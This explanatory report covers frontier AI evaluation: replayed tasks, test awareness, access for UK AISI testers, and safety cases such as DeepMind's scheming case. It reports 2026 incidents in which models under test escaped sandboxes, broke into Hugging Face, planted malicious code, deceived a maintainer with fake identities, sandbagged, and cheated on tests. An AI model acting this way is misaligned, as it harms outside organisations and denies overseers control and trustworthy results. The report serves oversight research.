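Developers can test a model by replaying real situations instead of inventing them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

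The replay was fairly convincing. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Test awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though awareness they did not write down still might.

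A replay also covers only what people have already asked of earlier models. OpenAI's staff differ from the public, and neither group's records contain many examples of what an attacker would try with a more capable model. The sample is large enough to compare rates of behaviour that occurs about once in 1,600 tasks, as Astra's serious flags did, but it has only about a 5% chance of including behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks.

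Testers with access to a model's internal activity might look there for signs that it recognises a test, instead of relying on what it writes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that a simple probe could distinguish tests from real use by reading the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3. But in the Institute's auditing exercise, probes that correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models also flagged benign ones, and the team found it hard to decide when to trust the results. A probe for test awareness is even harder to check, because researchers have no independent way to establish whether a model has recognised a test.

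Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include among their priorities for safety research evaluations that still work when a model can recognise them. Developers can also try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles. Disguised tests would be unnecessary for a model that did this, but to confirm that it did, testers would have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, using records that usually only the developer holds.

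## What limits testing in practice: access, timing and accidents?

Outside testers depend on developers for access to models and for records of how people use them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot legally demand either, so it relies on voluntary agreements with the companies, most of which are headquartered in the United States or China. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it judges a model less safe than the developer does. Better tests would not solve these problems, since AISI would still need access to a model to test it.

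### Who decides whether testers get a model?

Voluntary access has sometimes worked well. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking skills. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

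Five months later AISI did not get access to a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. In the letter, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the model's release that "no organisations outside of the US had access". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

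The best-known explanation comes from Politico, which reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its unnamed sources were a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. In the official's account, as reported in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to secure American systems before allies received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg and that OpenAI declined to comment.

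The White House probably did make the request, since unnamed officials of both governments gave the same account. Its effect is less certain, because the US official said that reviewing models first had been American policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before release. Both can be true if the US review of Astra finished early enough, but nobody has said publicly that it did. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to keep Mythos 5.1 in the United States. Business Standard notes that earlier in the year the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

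The reported dispute lasted less than three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent several weeks working with US officials and AI companies to "retain" early access, which suggests it had thought that access was at risk.

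Narayan's announcement of a test of a Google model does not show that the White House withdrew the reported request, which concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The government did not list every model under test or say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quotes Narayan as "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

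The American position, as the unnamed official described it, has a reasonable basis. A model that is good at finding security flaws could be used against American systems, and each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of theft. But if governments and companies withhold the models that worry them most, the models that AISI can test will be less dangerous, on average, than the ones it can't. Reassuring results from AISI would then be weak evidence that the most dangerous models are safe. The Commons committee wants the government to have statutory powers of access, but a British law might have little force against a foreign company under pressure from its own government.

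### What happens before the tests for release?

AISI usually receives a model shortly before the public does. By then the developer may have been using it internally for some time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how, during this period, staff could misuse the model, outsiders could steal it, or it could take harmful actions on its own. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms.

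AISI now treats this as a pressing problem. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that rapid progress in recent months has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, especially because risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to work out better practices with the companies, which could later inform formal technical standards. It does not seek to impose requirements, so its influence over training and internal use would also depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

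In one such incident, on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment got onto the web and contacted another company's chatbot. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* attributes the escape to a misconfigured server and reports that OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. Tests before release could not have prevented this, because the model was still in training.

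Internal use can also reveal behaviour that earlier tests missed. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while the company was monitoring internal use. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test thoroughly in a short time. A longer review might have caught more, but if a problem appears only after days of real work, testers need days of realistic work to find it and must repeat that work for each new version.

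The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that tests before deployment are still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favors relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and repeatedly deciding whether to keep them in use. OpenAI has adopted some of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before outsiders receive it. During training, the company is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model.

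Developers can also run evaluations throughout training and correct problems before a model is finished. This is better than waiting until the end, but if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a particular test, the model may learn to pass that test without becoming safer. Business Standard observed in November that much of the testing still takes place within the companies, so outsiders see little of it. Before release, governments therefore depend largely on what developers choose to tell them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in British policy.

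### When models under test attacked real organisations

Testers check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by asking it to attack a target that is supposed to be a practice system. In 2026, however, several models attacked real systems during tests.

The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI ran them without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find information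 that would help them solve the test or get around it.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that the company found no changes to the public models and datasets it hosts. But the agents had reached systems that Hugging Face used to run its business.

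In the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found these cases among more than 141,000 test runs and later counted a fourth. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of records, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

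In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed that a model had broken into their systems, so testers can't count on victims to report such accidents.

One mistake can also affect several companies. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in a test run by the security firm Irregular, in which the made-up name of a target happened to match a real website. The model attacked the website, treating it as part of the exercise. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. If several developers buy tests from the same firm, their results can share the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had built its own test.

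### AISI's own incident

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

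In the most serious, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome, and only narrowly.

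AISI identified several causes. The challenge was difficult, and mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to deceive real people, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI's staff contained the incident within about an hour of receiving the alert.

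Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 oversteps in 21% of such tests. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It also can't say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

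The accident happened partly because AISI failed to act on what its own tests had shown. According to its list of publications, it had reported a week earlier that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In April it had described an agent that worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organisation was running it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

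AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran so that it could flag or block actions outside the task, and review the design of the tests and their environments. The review includes checking that an agent can solve each task as intended.

AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made all three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. It called this the first phase of the work. The accident had interrupted AISI's most sensitive tests for about two months, during which OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. AISI continued some testing, and on 28 September it published results on Astra from simulated attacks.

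### What do safer tests cost in realism?

Testers can see what an attacker could do with a model under conditions such as internet access and disabled safeguards, but these conditions also allow the model to harm outsiders. According to Diario TI, a test that is too closed may hide a model's abilities, while a poorly controlled connection shifts the risk to people who never agreed to take part.

Not all of the 2026 incidents illustrate this trade-off. Anthropic's partner intended its tests to be offline, so connecting them to the internet by mistake endangered outsiders for no benefit. Careful checks could prevent that without making the tests much less realistic. OpenAI also meant to isolate its models before the Hugging Face breach, but its sandbox was not strong enough. AISI did choose realism, but it gave its agents more freedom than they needed. It wanted them to be able to download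 tools, and access to a short list of approved sites would have been enough for that.

An open internet connection can make a test less informative. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its score would then partly reflect its ability to find the answers rather than the skill the test was meant to measure.

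In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask developers and testers to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default. They also want an international body to set standards for containing such models, and a public record of containment failures. They attribute the breaches to poor basic security as well as to the models' behaviour.

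OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using a stored copy of the web instead. It also had its strongest models look for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection. Some models escaped their sandboxes, and others exchanged messages between machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security.

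That claim is hard to check, since OpenAI can count only the attempts it knows about. Like any capability test, OpenAI's search for weaknesses cannot rule out escape routes that the models did not find. TechCentral.ie notes that OpenAI expects more powerful models may discover weaknesses it does not know about. The company also considers complete isolation impractical for now, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

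Testers therefore have to plan for containment to fail. In October three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. SC Media suggests that testers also record how they configured each run. If a fault turns up later, they can then work out which results it affected.

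These precautions make accidents less likely and less damaging, but they also change what a test can measure. A model given a stored copy of the web can read it, but cannot open an account or persuade a stranger to approve its code. AISI had never seen a model direct such deception at real people before, and did so only because the agents could reach them. Testers could replace strangers with actors or other AI models, but the result would then depend on how realistically the substitutes behaved. The model might also realise that it was in a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often suspected during AISI's exercises.

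Live monitoring can also make test results incomplete or inaccurate. If a monitor stops an agent at its first forbidden action, testers learn that the agent attempted an attack but not whether it would have worked. If the monitor stops harmless runs by mistake, the model's score will be too low. Testers can reduce both problems by letting the agent run longer before intervening, but this gives it more time to do damage.

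A sensible compromise is to increase realism in stages. Diario TI recommends starting with simulated networks, then moving to authorised targets with decoy data, and allowing contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases and with human approval. Testers can measure many hacking skills in the first two stages, because a copy of a program can contain the same flaws as the original. They will learn less about how a model treats real people or what it does with several days of open internet access. A model's failure to cause harm in an isolated test is also weaker evidence of safety, because the isolation may have blocked the route it would have used.

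## How can better tools and safety cases make evaluations worth more?

Realistic and secure tests take a lot of engineering, and testing teams have often built them from scratch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own tools to save them this work. Better tools can make a test result more reliable, but someone still has to argue from the result to a conclusion about safety. Engineers in other industries write that argument down in a safety case, and AI developers have begun to do the same.

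### AISI's public tools

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the results. The AI Security Institute's documentation, *Inspect*, lists built-in components for prompting a model, giving it tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having one model grade another. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of skills such as coding and reasoning.

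Inspect mainly makes results easier to reproduce and compare. If testers run two models through the same procedure with the same scoring rule, a difference in the scores is more likely to reflect a difference between the models. Inspect also keeps detailed logs, so testers can recheck old results when they learn something new. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by rereading old transcripts.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research abandoned its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because Inspect had secure sandboxes for agents that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other government institutions have adopted it. This is AISI's own account, and it shows that testers find Inspect useful but doesn't show that their conclusions have become more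 accurate.

Scores can still depend on the framework, as METR found when it moved its tests to Inspect and measured a shorter time horizon for OpenAI's o3. If everyone uses Inspect, that effect no longer distorts comparisons between organisations, but it may make every organisation underestimate the same model. A bug in Inspect could also affect AISI, Apollo and METR at once. Because the code is public, outsiders can look for such a bug, and more than 240 people have contributed to it.

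The Engineering Playbook, which AISI published in June 2026, covers the rest of the equipment a testing team needs. It has five layers, and a team can adopt any of them separately.

| Layer | What it provides | Difficulty it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | A framework for writing and scoring tests, including agent tasks | Results that others cannot reproduce or compare |
| Isolate | Containment to match the risk of each test | Agents that reach outside systems |
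| Connect | A controlled link to the companies that supply models | Poor records and unplanned costs |
| Run | The machines, data and computing power that researchers work with | Time spent on building infrastructure |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for the largest models with public weights | Reliance on developers to run those models |

The last layer gives testers some independence, but only for models whose weights anyone can download. For other models, AISI still needs the developer's permission. Testers must also decide for themselves how much freedom to give an agent. About a month after publishing the Playbook, AISI ran the security challenge in which agents with open internet access tried to deceive real people.

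The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a checklist for elicitation. Research it cites suggests that good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power, so a team that overlooks a technique could badly underestimate a model. A checklist makes such oversights less likely, but it can include only techniques that somebody has already found, so testers can't use it to determine when they have reached the model's limit.

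Governments have also begun to agree on methods. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network's first guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) is for outside testers who run automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep logs and make results comparable, for example by paying attention to the model's settings and the scoring criteria.

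Members of the network have also published their own advice. France's institute recommends that testers first establish what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. If Anthropic had published such a threshold before it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological risk, readers could have judged the company's conclusion for themselves. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods but to withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. Withholding the questions protects the public and keeps them out of training data, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking their quality.

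### Checking a company without seeing its secrets

In 2023, the UK government also planned tools for verifying that companies follow rules and for working with sensitive data. Inspect and the Playbook do neither, because they help testers who already have access to a model.

A cryptographic hash could help an inspector check whether a company is still using the model that AISI tested. When AISI runs its tests, the company could publish the hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the hash, but nobody could work out the weights from the hash. The inspector would still need a way to confirm that the company's servers were running the weights that match it.

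Secure hardware could protect both the developer's and the tester's secrets during a test. The developer would load the model, and the tester the questions, into a computer designed so that even its owner cannot read what is inside. The tester would receive the scores without seeing the model's weights, and the developer would not see the questions. Secure hardware is familiar in other areas of computing, but attackers have found flaws in it, and it is not yet a routine part of AI oversight.

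A proposal OpenAI made at the end of 2026 shows why such tools would be useful. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. It would define those levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published results for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that results are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore pass an agreed level without outsiders being able to tell, and OpenAI left open how to enforce the rule.

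For now, governments may get more from human assessors than from software. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, maps five current practices for preventing misuse, such as filtering training data and controlling access. It classes only one of them, evaluation before release, as a governance measure. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a broader kind of oversight in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published a month later. They argue that embedded assessments can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices, and can adapt to what the assessors find. For example, an assessor inside a company could ask to see how staff handle alarms, which no test of the model would reveal.

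### How a safety case works

A safety case has three parts: a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so a safety case does not have to show that harm is impossible.

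Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot will not help people make a certain poison. As evidence, the developer cites a trial in which novices with the chatbot did no better than novices without it. It argues that the people in the trial resemble those who might attempt an attack and had as much time to learn as an attacker would. A reviewer then points out that some attackers are trained chemists, and the trial tested only novices.

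That objection is a "defeater", a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Testing a thousand more novices would not answer it. The developer could run a trial with chemists, limit the claim to novices, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. An assessor who saw only the trial's result might not have noticed that the claim depended on who took part.

Anthropic, which published sketches of possible safety cases in 2024, wants a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check and that ideally sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The argument does not have to be a mathematical proof of safety in the real world, which Anthropic thinks is probably infeasible for an AI system. Anthropic says a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. If the limit on the probability of catastrophe has to be as low as the one for airliners, developers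 cannot establish it by counting tests without failures and must rely mostly on the rest of the argument.

### Should developers have to justify every assumption?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a rule to expose weak arguments. They begin with the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes for the dangerous ones. If the model fails the proxy tasks however hard the evaluators try to get it to succeed, they conclude that it is probably safe to deploy. The table shows the assumptions behind that conclusion and how far Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify each one.

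| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possible, but hard against a state | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task | Possible with enough expertise | Unclear how |
| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Possible if they have better access than attackers | Unclear how |

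The second assumption is demanding, because a proxy task can support a claim of safety only if a model must be able to do it to succeed at the dangerous task. If a model can cause the same harm without the tested skill, its failure on the proxy provides little reassurance.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind forecasts of what future models will be able to do. One is that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power. They think evaluators might manage this if developers had to report those changes honestly. They also note that forecasters have no established record of accuracy.

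Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. Developers could withhold details that would give attackers new ideas. They would have to stop developing a high-risk system if tests showed that it was too likely to be dangerous, or if the experts were not convinced that the assumptions very probably held. Barnett and Thiergart would still want developers who cannot justify the assumptions to run the tests, since the results are informative, but those developers could not cite the results as proof of safety.

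"Very probably" could be a difficult standard to meet. If each of the three assumptions in the table independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 73%. To be 95% sure of all three, a developer would need to be about 98% sure of each. The model might still be safe if an assumption were false, but the test results would no longer show that it was.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule, applied strictly, would probably stop much of the development it covers. Someone who opposes a halt may reject the whole rule for that reason. But requiring developers to publish their assumptions would be useful even without requiring them to stop, because outsiders could see which parts of a developer's case were weakest and researchers would know what to work on.

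### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 that goes some way towards this. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by pursuing such goals, but did not try to prove that the model had none.

The argument rests on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is working. DeepMind argued as follows:

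1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of them.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute at least one of them. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on proxy tasks.

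Relying on two abilities gives DeepMind some room for error. If it was 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked awareness, and any errors in the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. But if the model held back in every test, DeepMind might be wrong about both abilities at once, and the second judgement would add little.

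In April 2026 six reviewers from outside DeepMind published their assessment of its safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, which came to about four person-months for the group. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They searched each step of the safety case for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, and built counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the most important parts of the case.

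### Does severe harm require stealth?

The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to powerful systems caused the harm without having to hide anything, and the ordinary checks failed.

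These examples weaken DeepMind's first premise without refuting it. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers define it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The Knight Capital loss was too small to meet that definition. Both cases were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a deliberately harmful change past its overseers. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage before anyone can stop it. A model might need to deceive its overseers only once, perhaps with something that looked like an honest mistake, and that could take much less skill than sustained sabotage.

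DeepMind had little evidence against this possibility. It claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported this with a short paragraph about how well companies have controlled their employees in the past, with no worked examples or formal analysis of threats. They also doubt that overseeing employees is a good guide to overseeing AI. Models work faster than people, can make the same mistake across many copies, and may produce more output than anyone can check.

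### What the tests of Gemini showed

The reviewers assessed the second premise by asking how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. In the review's main text, they gave verbal ratings rather than numbers, explaining that numbers would have been highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence were not independent of one another.

They rated the results as moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave the same two ratings for situational awareness. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and DeepMind had not made clear which tools or how much memory the model might have when its staff used it.

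The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This matters especially in a case about scheming, because a model with enough stealth and awareness would be well placed to hide both in a test. Low scores show that the model lacks these abilities only if it is not hiding them, which is a large part of what the tests were supposed to establish. Other evidence could help. For example, if further training on the same tasks failed to improve the scores, sandbagging would be less likely, though AISI's sandbagging exercise showed that better scores after training would not prove that the model had been sandbagging.

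Even a sound safety case would soon be out of date. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind assumes that if a model does not reach the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. But developers want models to understand the situation they are in, so they are likely to improve one of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

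### How fair was the review?

The reviewers called DeepMind's tests thoughtful, commended the company for making them public, and found its safety case unusually open about its structure and weaknesses. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers thank DeepMind for the clarification but report no response to their criticisms.

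The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or had published it as exploratory research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the opposite bias in a developer's own case. They had no access to DeepMind's internal risk assessments, so some of the gaps they found may be gaps only in what it published. Their findings show that the published argument was too weak to justify a high-stakes decision, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

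Their review also shows that outside scrutiny takes time. Six people working full time could have done the same amount of work in under three weeks, but it was only one round of criticism, and there was no reply from DeepMind to assess. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, reviewers would need to start while the developer was still training the model.

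### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has proposed requiring a written argument for safety at that stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company writes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

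The guidelines ask for evidence about how a company trains a model as well as about the model itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests, and set limits that would block the training run if exceeded. The software that grades a model's work should not see the model's chain of thought, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well and conceals misbehaviour. Developers should also use their own models to look for ways out of the sandbox, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

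IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports other guidelines, under which several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. The executives responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data, so they can undo its influence.

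These measures address another of the reviewers' objections to DeepMind's case, that it relied only on tests of the product. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation designs, operates and monitors a product. Records of past warnings and how managers responded could show whether a manager would stop an expensive training run after a warning, which a test of the model cannot show.

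The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full. OpenAI has begun to do so, reporting in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, so a developer needs a separate argument for using or releasing the finished model. The managers with a veto know the model better than outsiders do, but they have more reason to accept a weak argument because they work for the company that wants to finish the run.

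Test results and good management cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. DeepMind has said elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, a developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers. A government could set the acceptable level of risk, as regulators do for aircraft, so that developers would know what they had to prove.

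Proving a safety claim would still require a reason to believe that a model will behave in new situations as it did in the tests. DeepMind based its claim about what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do on what the model did on particular tasks. The reviewers concluded from experience in other industries that black-box tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment. If developers understood how a model produces its behaviour, they might be able to explain why it lacks a dangerous ability instead of inferring this from failed attempts to find one.

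## What could foundational research supply that testing cannot?

Nobody has such an explanation for a leading model yet. If researchers found one, it would differ from a test result because it could cover situations that nobody had tried. The table lists four limits of testing and the knowledge that would remove each one.

| What tests cannot settle | Knowledge that would settle it | Research that might supply it |
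|---|---|---|
| The most a model could do with better prompts, tools or training | What the model has and has not learned, or proof that its surroundings withstand a given kind of attack | Interpretability, mathematical guarantees |
| Whether a harmful behaviour is rare enough | An argument that covers every possible input at once | Mathematical guarantees |
| How a model behaves when it takes a situation for real | A way to find the recognition of a test inside the model and switch it off | Interpretability |
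| What a model tends to do in situations nobody has tried, or where people can't judge its work | An understanding of why it makes its choices, and training that rewards honesty | Interpretability, supervision of more capable systems |

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that other governments, companies and charities also support. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for these researchers: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt it. Research on containing untrusted systems, by restricting what they can reach and watching what they do, addresses the first question. Evaluations can help researchers judge a proposed answer to either question, but researchers must first come up with one.

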